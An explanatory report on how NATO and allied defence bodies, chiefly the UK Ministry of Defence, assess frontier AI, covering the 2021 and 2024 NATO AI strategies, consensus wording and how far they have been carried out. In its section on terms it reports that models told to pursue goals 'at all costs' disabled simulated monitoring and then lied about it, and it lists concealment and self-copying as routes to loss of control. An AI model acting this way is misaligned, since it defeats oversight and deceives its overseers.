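# How NATO and Allied Defence and Intelligence Bodies Assess Frontier AI

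## The terms, the institutions and the kinds of document

NATO, a military alliance of 32 countries in North America and Europe, adopted its first artificial intelligence strategy in 2021. Since then the alliance, its members' defence ministries and intelligence services, and partners such as Australia, Japan and South Korea have published strategies, forecasts, threat reports and speeches about AI. Much of this material deals with ordinary military tasks such as sorting satellite images, planning operations or countering enemy propaganda. A smaller part deals with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, and the possibility that these models could help someone kill large numbers of people or could escape their operators' control.

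Working out these institutions' views on that smaller part takes some care because key terms change meaning between documents. Statements agreed by 32 governments can also appear on the same website, under the same logo, as work by a few analysts that no government approved.

### Terms

General-purpose AI can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing computer code and interpreting images, whereas older systems did one. *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, a 2023 paper by the UK Government Office for Science, defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the best of the day. The models that fit this definition therefore change over time. In October 2023 the term meant models of the GPT-4 generation, but a ministry using it in 2026 meant much stronger systems.

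*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) provides a baseline for what leading AI systems can do. It is a scientific synthesis with input from over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. Leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks of many steps with little human direction (hence "agentic AI"), could reliably finish some programming jobs that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. In one competition, an agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Leading systems still had trouble counting the objects in a picture. The report draws on evidence published before December 2025, so it understates what the models of 2026 can do.

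Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires this at "all or almost all" cognitive tasks, and call such a system hypothetical. The UK government paper explains that experts define AGI differently, so they will also dispute whether a given system qualifies. The experts consulted for the paper predicted that the first AGI would arrive anywhere from 2025 to 2070, or never, and the paper notes that many of those who predicted it soonest had a commercial interest in the prediction. The paper discusses capabilities instead, because a model can be dangerous without being an AGI. So when an official document does not mention AGI, its writers may have given no thought to very powerful AI, or they may have considered it and preferred other words.

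Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, whether a person misuses an AI system or the system itself causes the damage. Existential risk is narrower and worse, since it concerns the survival of humanity. The UK paper found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future frontier AI, but added that many experts thought one highly unlikely. The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" for the danger of large-scale harm from powerful models, whereas Bengio and colleagues use it for the diffuse effects of wide adoption, such as lost jobs.

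Bengio and colleagues define loss of control more strictly, as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.

- The system has abilities that can defeat oversight, such as concealing what it does, carrying out long plans and copying itself to other computers.
- It has a propensity to use them harmfully. A person may have instructed it to, or it may be misaligned, meaning that its behaviour conflicts with what people intended.
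- Somebody has deployed it where it can do damage: in a critical system, with wide access and with permission to act.

Existing systems were judged, on evidence from 2025, to lack the necessary abilities. Agents lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. But when laboratory researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", some disabled simulated monitoring and then gave false accounts of what they had done. Expert opinion on the eventual outcome ranges from human extinction to little harm. Some experts think the necessary abilities will never arrive or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

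All this describes active loss of control. In passive loss of control, people stop supervising the system. The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the UK parliament's upper house, lists the causes as decisions too fast, complex or opaque to follow, misplaced trust in the machine, and competitive pressure to automate. Requiring an officer to approve every strike guards against passive loss of control but does much less against a system that deceives the officer. A slightly looser definition of loss of control than that of Bengio and colleagues is more useful for reading official texts. It covers any situation where an AI system acts outside human oversight and people cannot readily correct or stop it.

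### Three subjects that share a heading

Official texts on "AI and security" tend to mix three subjects. The first is military use of AI by a country's own forces. The second is use by adversaries, such as a hostile state or criminal group employing AI for cyberattacks, disinformation or weapons. The third is hazard from the AI system itself, from unreliability to loss of control. Each calls for a different response. A defence ministry can manage its own use through testing and rules, and an intelligence service can watch an adversary, but neither of these does much about a model that misbehaves inside the company that built it.

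NATO's published summary of its 2024 AI strategy mixes the three subjects. Its four aims are to set an example of responsible use, speed up adoption, manage risks to the allies' own AI, and guard against adversaries' use. The section on adversaries also describes safety concerns from emerging AI as significant, above all for military use, and that sentence could belong under any of the three subjects. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, likewise covers intentional misuse and unintended problems of control in one sentence, but it separates them with "or".

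These subjects overlap in practice. An adversary could deliberately build a system that nobody can control. A country's own forces could also create the third condition for loss of control, because a command network is critical by nature and an agent is of little use there without access and permissions. But a government's worry about Chinese drones is not a view on misaligned AI, and counting it as one would inflate the evidence.

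### Who speaks for NATO

The North Atlantic Council is NATO's principal political decision-making body, and every member has a representative on it. It heads a network of committees and often works from their reports. The Council never votes. According to NATO, members consult until they reach a decision acceptable to all, committees at every level do the same, and the resulting decisions express the collective will of all member states. This rule is customary, and the Swedish defence research agency FOI (2024) notes that the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 does not mention it.

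"Collective will" may be too strong a phrase. The Congressional Research Service (2003), which advises the US Congress, describes consensus as a process in which no government states an objection. In its example, the Kosovo conflict, Greece was deeply uncomfortable with going to war against Serbia but knew that its allies wanted to, and kept quiet. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, has described the "silence procedure", in which officials circulate a text and treat it as adopted if nobody formally objects. An agreed NATO text therefore shows that all members could accept the wording, though some may have cared a good deal about a given sentence and others may barely have read it.

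Three other NATO bodies appear often in writing on AI, and none of them can commit the members.

Allied Command Transformation (ACT) is the one of NATO's two strategic commands that works out how allied forces should change, train and fight in the future. It has led NATO's work on cognitive warfare, the alliance's term for activity meant to gain an advantage by affecting how people think, decide and behave.

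The Science and Technology Organization (STO) runs joint research and advises NATO's leaders. Much of its published advice is strategic foresight, the structured study of possible futures, which planners use to test plans rather than to predict the future. This work treats AI as one of the "emerging and disruptive technologies" (EDTs), a category in which NATO also includes quantum technology and biotechnology. The main current report, *Science and Technology Macro Trends 2025–2045*, came out in April 2025. NATO's deputy secretary general, Radmila Shekerinska, wrote a foreword, which gives the report standing but does not bind any government. The report carries a disclaimer that its contents are not the official position of NATO or any member.

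The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) buys, builds and runs the alliance's networks and software. It looks at AI from the position of a buyer and operator, and the main evidence of its views is what it installs.

These bodies also borrow from one another. The STO had support from Allied Command Transformation (ACT) and NCIA for its 2025 report, and ACT has published an article on future warfare that relays an STO report. Treating such publications as independent evidence may mean counting one judgement several times. Centres of excellence carry NATO's name but are outside its command structure. The front matter of *The NextGen Information Environment*, from NATO StratCom COE, the strategic communications centre in Riga, includes a notice that the views in it are not NATO's.

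### Who speaks for Britain

In Britain the Ministry of Defence runs the armed forces and decides how they may use AI, so its documents tend to focus on military use. Documents from the three intelligence agencies tend to focus on threats. MI5, the domestic security service, deals with terrorism, espionage and sabotage inside the country. MI6 recruits and runs agents abroad. GCHQ intercepts communications and operates in cyberspace, and is one of Britain's main links to the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), GCHQ's public arm, publishes far more than its parent agency because it advises companies and citizens on how to protect their networks.

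The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a civilian body within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government launched it at the 2023 summit as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025, officially to reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications. Its staff test frontier models for dangerous behaviour, design ways to keep AI systems under control and fund research on alignment. AISI does not speak for the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, but it has published first-hand test results, which most defence bodies have not.

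Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, said in October 2025 that organisations such as MI5, GCHQ and AISI should be thinking about AI systems that evade human oversight. He did not mention the Ministry of Defence, but a list of examples in a speech is weak evidence of which bodies are responsible.

### What each kind of document can show

For someone who wants to know settled policy, six kinds of document fall into a rough order, strongest first.

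- Every member government clears a negotiated text, which addresses officials, armed forces and outsiders alike, and it can show the wording that all of them would accept.
- Ministers clear a ministry policy for their own forces, officials and suppliers, and it can show what one country has told its people to do.
- Senior military staffs clear doctrine for commanders and planners (in NATO the members ratify it and may record reservations), and it can show how forces should fight with the equipment they have or soon will have.
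- The leaders of an intelligence service clear its annual threat report for parliament and the public, and it can show which dangers they rank highly, from espionage to hybrid activity (hostile acts short of open war, such as sabotage and disinformation), but seldom the secret evidence behind the ranking.
- The speaker and a small circle of advisers clear a speech for the press, the public and foreign listeners, and it can show what the head of an organisation wants people to take seriously.
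- The issuing body's own staff clear a foresight report for senior planners, and it can show which futures the analysts thought worth considering.

Two further kinds of evidence do not fit on this scale, because they answer other questions.

- The testing body clears a technical test for developers, engineers and officials, and it can show what a named model did under stated conditions, for instance on a cyber range, a simulated network for measuring whether a model can carry out an attack.
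- Nobody clears conduct as a text and it may have no intended audience, but what a government buys, bans, signs or leaves undone can show which of its words it will pay for.

The ranking of these documents as evidence depends on the question. A threat report contains a threat assessment, a judgement of an adversary's capability and intent, and is better evidence on that subject than most negotiated texts. A good test is better evidence of what a model can do than anything else in either list.

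Conduct is especially useful as a check on the rest. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that year repeated the pledge. The House of Lords Library recorded that the government had published no such bill by January 2026. The delay alone does not show whether the government had lost interest, had a crowded timetable or wanted to write a better law.

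The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) shows why it matters which document a statement comes from. The STO's 2025 report says that generative AI would transform research and that AGI, if anyone develops it, would have even more revolutionary effects. Under the report's disclaimer, that statement does not commit any government to this view. If the 2024 AI strategy had included it, officials from all 32 allies could have read it beforehand, any ally could have blocked it, and a defence planner could later have cited it in a request for money. The strategy's published summary does not mention AGI, but it does refer to "frontier or foundation AI models", a phrase to which no ally objected.

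The absence of any mention of AGI is harder to interpret. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) reported at the time that NATO had released only a summary with few details, so the full text may go further. A single government can also keep a word out of an agreed document even if most of the others would have accepted it. Foresight does inform some of NATO's strategy. Its newer science and technology strategy, which replaced one from 2018, takes account of the trends in the STO's 2025 report.

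## NATO's agreed AI strategy of 2021 and its 2024 revision

NATO has two negotiated texts on AI, and such texts are the best evidence of an alliance's settled policy. Defence ministers agreed the first strategy on 21 October 2021, and NATO released a revision on 10 July 2024, during its Washington summit.

NATO appears to have published only summaries of its 2021 AI strategy and the 2024 revision. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute noted in November 2021 that only a summary of the original was public, and NATO (2024) linked its announcement of the revision to a summary alone. NATO has handled other technology strategies the same way. Defence ministers endorsed one on 5G, 6G and satellite communications in June 2026, and NATO published a summary that November, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO accelerates adoption of 5G, 6G to counter cyber and hybrid threats*.

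### What the allies agreed in 2021

The first strategy has the four aims that the revision later kept almost word for word: responsible use, faster adoption, protection of the allies' own AI, and defence against malicious use by states and non-state actors. Its core is the six Principles of Responsible Use. The members and the alliance itself promise that any AI application they build or think of fielding will follow these principles at every stage of its life. In plain terms, the principles in the summary from NATO are:

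- Lawfulness: forces develop and use AI within national and international law, including the laws of war and human rights law where these apply.
- Responsibility and accountability: people use "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and a human being answers for the result.
- Explainability and traceability: the people who need to understand a system can do so, and can check the methods, sources and procedures behind it.
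- Reliability: each application has an explicit, well-defined use, and testers check that it is safe, secure and robust in that use for as long as it is in service.
- Governability: operators can notice unintended consequences, and can disengage or switch off a system that behaves in ways nobody intended.
- Bias mitigation: developers take active steps to minimise unintended bias in systems and data, for instance against people of one sex or ethnicity.

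The allies based the six principles on commitments they already had and made clear that existing obligations still came first. Breaking Defense pointed out that the principles strongly reflect the five ethical principles for AI that the US Defense Department had adopted a year earlier. Some allies already had national principles, so NATO's version serves as a baseline.

Governability comes closest of the six principles to addressing loss of control over an AI system. It suits a system that an ally deploys, monitors and can turn off. The strategy assumes that the operator will notice bad behaviour and that the off switch will work. A model that can conceal what it is doing would undermine the first assumption and perhaps the second. The principle also covers only AI that allies develop or consider deploying, so it leaves out models still in a company's laboratory.

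The reliability principle is hard to apply to general-purpose models for a different reason. Its requirement of a "well-defined" use suits a program that spots tanks in satellite photographs, because testers can show it thousands of photographs and count the mistakes. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses. Testers could still certify one application built on such a model, such as a tool that summarises logistics reports, but a commander could learn little from that certificate about what the same model might do with other tools and instructions. In fairness, the 2021 strategy predates ChatGPT by a year.

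The rest of the 2021 summary is mostly about protecting allied systems. The allies expected hostile states and other groups to exploit defects in allied AI, and called for security certification with audits that stress-test systems. They promised that NATO would assess risk or impact before deploying AI. The summary comes closest to discussing large-scale harm to civilians when it warns that AI could create weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

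### The board that applies the principles

NATO gave the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board the job of turning these general principles into instructions. NATO (2022) published a summary of the board's founding terms in October 2022, a year after the strategy. Each member country nominates one person to the board, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society.

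The board's first task was to produce toolkits, above all a certification standard for responsible AI. The founding terms describe it as a process standard, which sets out how a team should work rather than a score the finished system must reach. Within NATO's own organisation, the people in charge of AI projects periodically assess their own adherence to the principles, and NATO bodies must comply with the standard once the board issues it. But national governments "may choose" to use the toolkits, and the board shares lessons that they can adopt voluntarily.

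National forces own most of the alliance's weapons, so this scheme is compulsory for only the smaller share of allied military AI. Nikos Loutas, NATO's head of data and AI policy, has described the board as a way to keep the principles from being merely theoretical. According to Philippine News Agency's *NATO's AI strategy focuses on responsible use*, he explained that it gives guidance, sets limits and helps allies exchange information. The board's founders also required that its work not raise "unnecessary barriers to adopting AI at the speed of relevance". The founding terms do not task the board with examining commercial frontier models, but the founders finished those terms a few weeks before ChatGPT came out.

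### What changed in 2024

The revision opens with generative AI, which produces text, computer code, images and sound. The allies observed that people increasingly cannot tell its output from human work, and concluded that it was "vital for NATO to use these technologies, where applicable, as soon as possible". Breaking Defense described the tone as relatively optimistic.

The summary from NATO then sets out nine desired outcomes.

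- NATO's own organisation has more uses for AI, all of them in line with the principles.
- Allies take measurable steps to build AI into their forces through the process by which NATO assigns military capabilities to its members.
- The alliance has a workforce that is ready for AI.
- Staff have standards, assessment templates and review processes for responsible adoption.
- Allies understand AI better because NATO monitors its development, including its use by potential adversaries.
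- The alliance has the main parts of a shared network for testing and evaluation.
- AI systems across the alliance can work with one another, which NATO calls interoperability.
- NATO contributes more to international norms on responsible military use.
- Allies have measures for dealing with combinations of AI and other emerging and disruptive technologies (EDTs).

The largest practical change was in testing. In 2021 the allies had written only that national test centres "could support" their ambitions. In 2024 they asked for an alliance-wide system of testing, evaluation, verification (checking that a system meets its specification) and validation (checking that it does the job its users need). The system would draw on test centres affiliated with the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA), the NATO body that helps new companies develop military technology. These centres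 should be able to determine whether an AI application is safe to use and consistent with the principles. As in 2021, the tests are of applications. The summary does not state whether the centres would get access to the underlying frontier model, which usually belongs to a private company.

| Subject | 2021 summary | 2024 summary | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims | Four | The same four, with "manage related risks" in the third | Kept |
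| Principles of Responsible Use | Full text of all six | Names of all six | Kept |
| Kinds of AI | AI in general | Generative AI; frontier or foundation models | Added |
| Foresight, energy use, supply of training data | Absent | Present | Added |
| Testing | National centres "could support" NATO | Alliance-wide network using DIANA's centres | Expanded |
| Disinformation | Public distrust of military AI | Elections, morale, trust in institutions, gendered narratives | Expanded |
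| Non-state actors | Present in the fourth aim and elsewhere | Absent; "adversarial use" instead | Dropped |
| Risk assessment before deployment | A promise by NATO | Assessment templates, no promise | Dropped |
| Critical infrastructure | Present | Absent | Dropped |
| Technology companies | Regular high-level political talks | A network of industry, universities and non-profit bodies | Replaced |

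The table compares summaries, so the full revision may contain everything in the "dropped" rows. According to the 2024 summary, the 2021 strategy had six outcomes, but the 2021 summary doesn't list them, so outsiders can't tell exactly which of the revision's nine outcomes are new.

Of the three dropped items, the reference to non-state actors matters most for catastrophic risk. The 2021 text plainly covered a terrorist group that used a model to help it make a weapon. The 2024 phrase "adversarial use" is loose enough to include such a group, but the other 2024 passages on adversaries refer to "potential adversaries and strategic competitors", which sounds much more like Russia and China.

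### The paragraphs that bear on frontier AI

The 2024 summary refers to frontier AI only once, in paragraph 3. The allies distinguish narrow AI, designed for specific tasks, from "emerging AI technologies, such as frontier or foundation AI models", which serve many purposes and can perform complex tasks. They add that the two involve different risks, actors and levels of complexity, but do not describe those risks in the paragraph.

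In paragraph 14, the allies call safety concerns "arising from emerging AI technologies" significant, particularly for military use. Paragraph 3 gives frontier models as an example of these technologies, so all 32 governments have in effect said that frontier models raise significant safety concerns. None of the later summit declarations goes as far.

The response in paragraph 14 is modest compared with the concern. NATO "must remain a proponent of responsible use behaviours" and should bring countries together to influence international norms. This is the only "must" in the summary, and it applies to advocacy. The summary does not call for tests of frontier models, conditions on the companies that supply them, or a plan in case one of these systems fails badly. It comes closest in paragraph 8, which calls on NATO to improve its understanding of "public and private AI safety bodies", testers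 and certifiers. Britain had set up one such body, its AI Safety Institute, the year before.

The summary uses its gravest language in paragraph 15, which lists disinformation, AI-enabled information operations, "the weaponization of gendered narratives" and gender-based violence that technology makes easier. The allies warn of "profound implications" and say these threats might affect elections, divide the alliance, demoralise societies and armed forces during a conflict, and lower trust in institutions. NATO's announcement presented these concerns as new to the strategy. In 2021 the allies had worried about disinformation mainly because it could turn the public against the military's use of AI, but by 2024 they were worried about its effects on the public itself. NATO's work on cognitive warfare starts from the same concern.

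Paragraph 16 calls for strategic foresight, including "anticipatory governance" (preparing rules before a technology arrives) and planning against alternative scenarios. In principle, a planner could use this work to consider what happens if AI systems come to match people at most cognitive work. But the paragraph is in the part of the summary on adversaries, and NATO's announcement describes foresight as a way to protect against adversaries' use of AI. Some later work has kept this focus on adversaries. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a paper from the Atlantic Council think tank based on work with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, examines how an enemy might attack the AI on which allied forces depend.

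The 2024 summary does not mention artificial general intelligence, loss of control or catastrophic risk, even in other words. It does not discuss AI systems that can do most of what people can do, escape their operators, or help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Apart from disinformation, the problems it covers are those of an organisation installing new equipment: data quality, energy, retraining, certification, and accountability when people and machines work as a team.

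### What leaders have agreed since

NATO (2024) issued the Washington declaration on the day the revised strategy came out. In it, the leaders made two promises on AI: to "implement our revised Artificial Intelligence Strategy", along with new strategies on quantum technology and biotechnology, and to "further promote principles of responsible use which underpin our work".

A year later, NATO's *The Hague Summit Declaration* (2025) no longer named AI. Instead, the leaders made a broad commitment to "harness emerging technology and the spirit of innovation".

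AI came back in July 2026, when NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* stated, "We are developing an interoperable transatlantic warfighting cloud and adopting powerful AI models." The leaders did not define "powerful", but the phrase is hard to read as excluding frontier models. The declaration does not mention the risks of these models, and it drops any mention of the principles of responsible use. It also does not address which allies may use the best American models. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that this dispute was taking place in the corridors and not in the formal talks.

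The omission of responsible AI from the Ankara text may not mean that the allies have stopped caring about it, because the text is short and leaves out much else. *Don't Look Back in Ankara* (DCU, 2026), a commentary from Dublin City University, contrasts its six clauses with the nearly forty points agreed at Washington. The Hague declaration had five clauses, and *Annotated 2025 NATO Summit Declaration* (Taylor, 2025) calls it the shortest in the history of NATO summits. The Ankara text also omits the commitments that leaders made in Washington on climate change and on women, peace and security.

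Still, the Ankara text does address AI, and it focuses on adoption. That is decent evidence of NATO's priorities, but it doesn't show that earlier commitments have been repealed. The six principles have no expiry date, and no newer AI strategy seems to have replaced the one from 2024.

Later agreements deal with buying technology in general. Under the Rapid Adoption Action Plan of 2025, allies committed to find, test and adopt new technological products, generally within 24 months. The Innovation Scale-Up Package, which NATO published at the Ankara summit, is meant to help small suppliers find customers, capital and factories. Alongside it, NATO released its first public list of areas in which it wants innovation: large land formations, air and missile defence, deep strike, medical evacuation and logistics. AI could help with all five but is not listed separately. It also has no separate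 entry in the list of main summit decisions from NATO (2026), where the technology item covers faster adoption, a contact point for industry and over $40 billion for defences against drones.

NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, has gone further than the agreed text. In a speech on 23 November 2026, he stressed that people must keep control over decisions made with the help of AI, according to Cotidianul's *Inteligența artificială schimbă regulile războiului*, a Romanian news report. His speech does not bind the members, but it suggests that the idea behind the principles still has support at the top of NATO.

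### How consensus shapes the wording

Nobody who drafted either AI strategy appears to have publicly described the negotiations. The available evidence about them comes from other NATO texts and from disputes in which the same governments took sides.

NATO ambassadors had approved the Ankara summit declaration beforehand, and Reuters had seen the text and reported on it a week early, according to Al Arabiya English's *NATO allies confirm ‘ironclad commitment’ to collective defense in summit declaration* (2026). The officials who wrote the sentence on powerful AI models therefore had time to consider it and clear it with their capitals, so it is unlikely to be a slip.

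Governments sometimes avoid a quarrel by leaving the subject out of a joint text. *NATO summit in The Hague* (2025), an analysis from the Polish research centre OSW, explains the five-point declaration as an attempt by the organisers to leave out contentious issues between the European allies and Canada on one side and the Trump administration on the other. In December 2026, a journalist suggested to Rutte that NATO could shoot down Russian drones and aircraft that enter allied airspace. Infostart's *NATO-ügyi közléssel érkezett Orbán Anita* (2026) reported his reply that the members had no consensus on this for now. When allies disagree on such a question, NATO as a body has no position to publish.

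Allies disagree on at least one AI issue, human control of autonomous weapons. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, 25 countries pledged not to let these weapons make life-and-death decisions completely outside human control. The United Kingdom and the United States did not sign, according to Defense News' *Survival of the quickest* (2025). Officials also differ on the merits of human control. At the same summit, Jeroen van der Vlugt, chief information officer of the Dutch defence ministry, thought AI's speed raised the question of whether a human in the loop improves decisions at all. A NATO strategy that included the Paris pledge would have needed British and American consent.

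The Principles of Responsible Use have softer language on the same point. They require "appropriate human-machine interaction" and "appropriate" levels of judgment, and each government can decide what is appropriate. Similar qualifiers ("as applicable", "where applicable", "where appropriate") recur across the two summaries. This wording lets allies that want strict human control and allies that want speed agree to the same text, but it also makes it hard to show that any of them has broken a commitment.

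Some of the wording looks as if several people wrote it and nobody did a final edit. For example, paragraph 10 of the revision calls on NATO to "accelerate the responsible adoption of AI capabilities in a responsible manner". One plausible explanation is that two delegations asked for the word "responsible" in different places, and nobody wanted to reopen the text to remove one.

Some phrases therefore deserve more weight than others. "Frontier or foundation AI models" is a description that commits no government to anything, while "Safety concerns ... are significant" is a judgement that any of the 32 allies could have asked to soften. None insisted on a weaker adjective, although a delegation that cared mainly about fast adoption may have accepted the sentence because it required nothing expensive.

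### How far the allies have carried it out

The nine outcomes make this hard to measure because almost any activity would satisfy them. They call for "an increasing range" of uses, "a growing range" of standards, "a deeper understanding" and "growing interoperability", but the published summary gives no figures or dates.

Adoption has clearly advanced. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who heads Allied Command Transformation, told Defense News in February 2025 that members were already using AI in commanders' cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and that it cut some analysis from hours or days to seconds. By July 2026 NATO had two pilots under its Rapid Adoption Action Plan, neither specific to AI: a catalogue of new products that might meet military requirements and a scheme for trying out technology in realistic conditions.

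Common rules have come more slowly. In May 2026 Major General Paul Lynch, a British Royal Marine who is NATO's deputy assistant secretary general for intelligence, told an industry conference that the 32 allies still share commercial intelligence data through exceptions and workarounds (Military Times, *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says*, 2026). He said NATO needed new policies on data use, guides to classification, contract frameworks and rules on what one country may release to another. AI made sharing harder, he said, because an ally that receives an AI-processed report has to ask whose model produced it and what training data, assumptions and confidence threshold were used. He wanted one common model and interface for commercial and national partners. He expected to learn "in the next few years" whether NATO would apply its usual rigour to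 AI before or after the technology outran the rules.

Five years after the allies adopted a principle of traceability, a senior NATO official was still listing basic questions about it as open. That is a poor sign for the standards and interoperability that the revision promised, but it doesn't prove failure. Lynch was speaking about intelligence data and asking specialists and vendors for help, which is a reason to emphasise what is missing.

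Vandier made a similar complaint to journalists in Brussels in November 2026, in remarks that Adevărul's *NATO mizează pe inteligența artificială pentru a conecta sistemele de armament* carried in Romanian. "We already have the technology," he said, but the allies lacked the capacity to share classified data at scale. Many AI systems run on the commercial clouds of Microsoft, Google and Oracle, and he called keeping secrets there a major problem.

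Vandier proposed using more AI to solve this problem. NATO has traditionally made different countries' equipment work together by agreeing a common technical standard. He suggested that AI could pass information between systems built to different standards, and could mask the sensitive parts of a secret file so that an ally receives only what it needs for the operation. This would save years of negotiation, but an AI system would decide, document by document, what one country reveals to another, and a mistake could expose a source or a war plan. Vandier warned that the allies would lose the war if they behaved like mules and slowed everything down.

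NATO founded its Review Board in 2022 with building trust as its first aim. At the NATO Edge conference in Izmir in November 2026, Vandier still called trust "the most important thing", and he now wanted people to trust AI agents too, according to The News International's *NATO warns of security risks as AI transforms modern warfare*.

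## AI policy in the British, French and German defence ministries

NATO leaves most of the rules for military AI to its members' defence ministries. A ministry's policy is good evidence of its priorities, its spending and what it lets its staff do, but not of when more capable AI will arrive, because the officials who write it usually take their forecasts from somebody else. British defence documents have touched on existential risk and artificial general intelligence (AGI), but the danger they raise most often is falling behind.

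### Britain's strategy of 2022

The Ministry of Defence published its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in June 2022, about five months before ChatGPT's release. The strategy warned that Britain must excel at using technologies such as AI "or increasingly fall behind our allies and competitors". The ministry called the spread of AI irresistible and wanted to use it everywhere from the back office to weapons. It also expected adversaries to use AI in ways that Britain would reject on legal, ethical or safety grounds.

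The ministry mentioned existential risk twice, in the summary and in a passage on future security policy. Both times it promised to keep a broad view of threats, "considering extreme and even existential risks which may arise". NATO's published AI strategies contain no similar promise. The ministry didn't define an existential risk or describe one. The dangers it discussed nearby were disinformation that could paralyse national decision-making, new weapons of mass destruction, and AI that speeds up escalation between nuclear powers. "Existential" could as easily mean a nuclear war as an AI system that escapes control.

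The second reading is less likely, because about a page later the ministry wrote, "As an enabling technology, AI is not itself a threat". That is consistent with existential risk only if the risk comes from what people do with AI.

"General AI" appears in a diagram of five levels of autonomy, from machines that people operate to "highly autonomous" ones. The ministry placed narrow AI across the upper three levels and general AI only under the top one, where systems make independent decisions within goals that humans define. It thus treated general AI as a component of future equipment, like a better engine. The ministry also assumed that the machine would pursue the goals people gave it, so its definition leaves out misaligned systems.

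The ministry was more specific about smaller failures. It expected AI-enabled forces to behave in unexpected ways, whether by design, through interactions between systems or after a cyberattack. It also expected some to malfunction, especially if armies cut safety standards to field them faster. The ministry feared that this could set off escalating violence, and proposed codes of conduct between states, including potential adversaries. It also promised that Britain will maintain "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times, whatever part AI plays in its strategic systems. This rules out letting a machine decide to launch, but still allows the use of AI in early warning or planning.

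The ministry's practical response to the extreme risks was to study them through wargames and scenarios with allies and academics. A week after publication, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, urged the ministry to also hire specialists in AI safety and set up an advisory panel on extreme risks from AI in defence.

### The rules on dependable AI

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, turned the strategy's ethical commitments into instructions. It applies to every defence project that includes AI, and staff have to follow any instruction that uses the word "must". Its five principles, which overlap heavily with NATO's six, are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability.

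The ministry refused to draw up a list of acceptable and unacceptable systems. It reasoned that compliance depends on how a system does its job, so designers could make most concepts acceptable by ensuring "meaningful human control". It conceded that a concept might be "fundamentally and intrinsically incapable" of being delivered safely and ethically, but thought this much less likely.

This reasoning suits a drone better than a frontier model. A project team can redesign a drone so that an operator approves each strike, but a team that rents a general-purpose model from an American company can't change how the company trained it. JSP 936's chapter on the life of an AI system covers planning, algorithm design, data collection and model development, but most of those stages are over before the ministry signs a contract for a rented model. A separate chapter covers suppliers, and the ministry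 acknowledged in its cover note that it needs assurance that commercial technology is safe and reliable. It also said that many of the supporting tools were still in development, and described the rules as "the aiming point or ideal end state".

The ministry has since built some of the machinery. According to UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI*, each of its major organisations has appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance. Everyday use of chatbots is another matter. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reported on the ministry's answer to a freedom of information request, which showed that it leaves individual staff to verify information that AI generates. A responsible officer can oversee a project with a name and a budget. A civil servant who pastes a chatbot's paragraph into a policy paper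 is much harder to spot. (The ministry did disclose that it had used AI to help write the cover page and foreword of JSP 936.)

### The defence review of 2025

*The Strategic Defence Review 2025* (Ministry of Defence, 2025) mentions AGI in one sentence, in its list of technologies "redefining warfare". It describes forecasts of when AGI will occur as "uncertain but shortening, with profound implications for Defence". This wording assumes AGI will occur, which is bolder than anything in NATO's agreed texts. The review doesn't give a date, name the forecasters or explain the implications.

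Unusually, three outsiders led the review: Lord Robertson, a politician; General Sir Richard Barrons, a retired soldier; and Fiona Hill, a foreign policy expert. The government endorsed their vision and accepted all 62 recommendations, but the sentence on AGI is background rather than a recommendation. Its inclusion shows that senior advisers took AGI seriously enough to mention it and that ministers were content to publish the result, but not that anyone in the ministry had a plan for AGI.

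The recommendations in the review's overview are about the AI that armies can use now. The reviewers made a shift towards autonomy and AI in conventional forces an immediate priority, and asked for:

- a protected Defence AI Investment Fund;
- a centre for uncrewed systems, with a first working version by February 2026;
- a "targeting web" in 2027, to link the forces digitally, for which the government has promised more than £1 billion;
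- the automation of 20% of human resources, finance and commercial work by July 2028.

None of these would be different if AGI were fifty years away. The ministry looks further ahead in its foresight series, *Global Strategic Trends*, but that series doesn't set policy.

### The letter of June 2026

The 2022 strategy was due for a refresh after two years. The defence secretary, John Healey, and four other Ministry of Defence leaders promised a successor, a "Defence Strategic Approach to AI", in a letter to all defence staff, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026). The new approach does not appear to have been published by December 2026, so the letter is the best guide to it.

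Healey and his colleagues took a much more dramatic view of the technology than their predecessors had. They told staff that AI models had surpassed "PhD-level intelligence" and that capabilities were "doubling every four months". They added that some people expected that by the end of 2027 AI would complete in hours what takes software engineers weeks.

They didn't explain what had doubled every four months, a rate equal to an eightfold rise in a year. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence from 2025, reported a smaller yearly rise in the length of programming tasks that agents could reliably finish. The ministry may have had newer results or a different measure in mind. Either way, it was repeating other people's numbers, so the letter is better evidence of how urgent its leaders think AI is than of how fast AI is improving.

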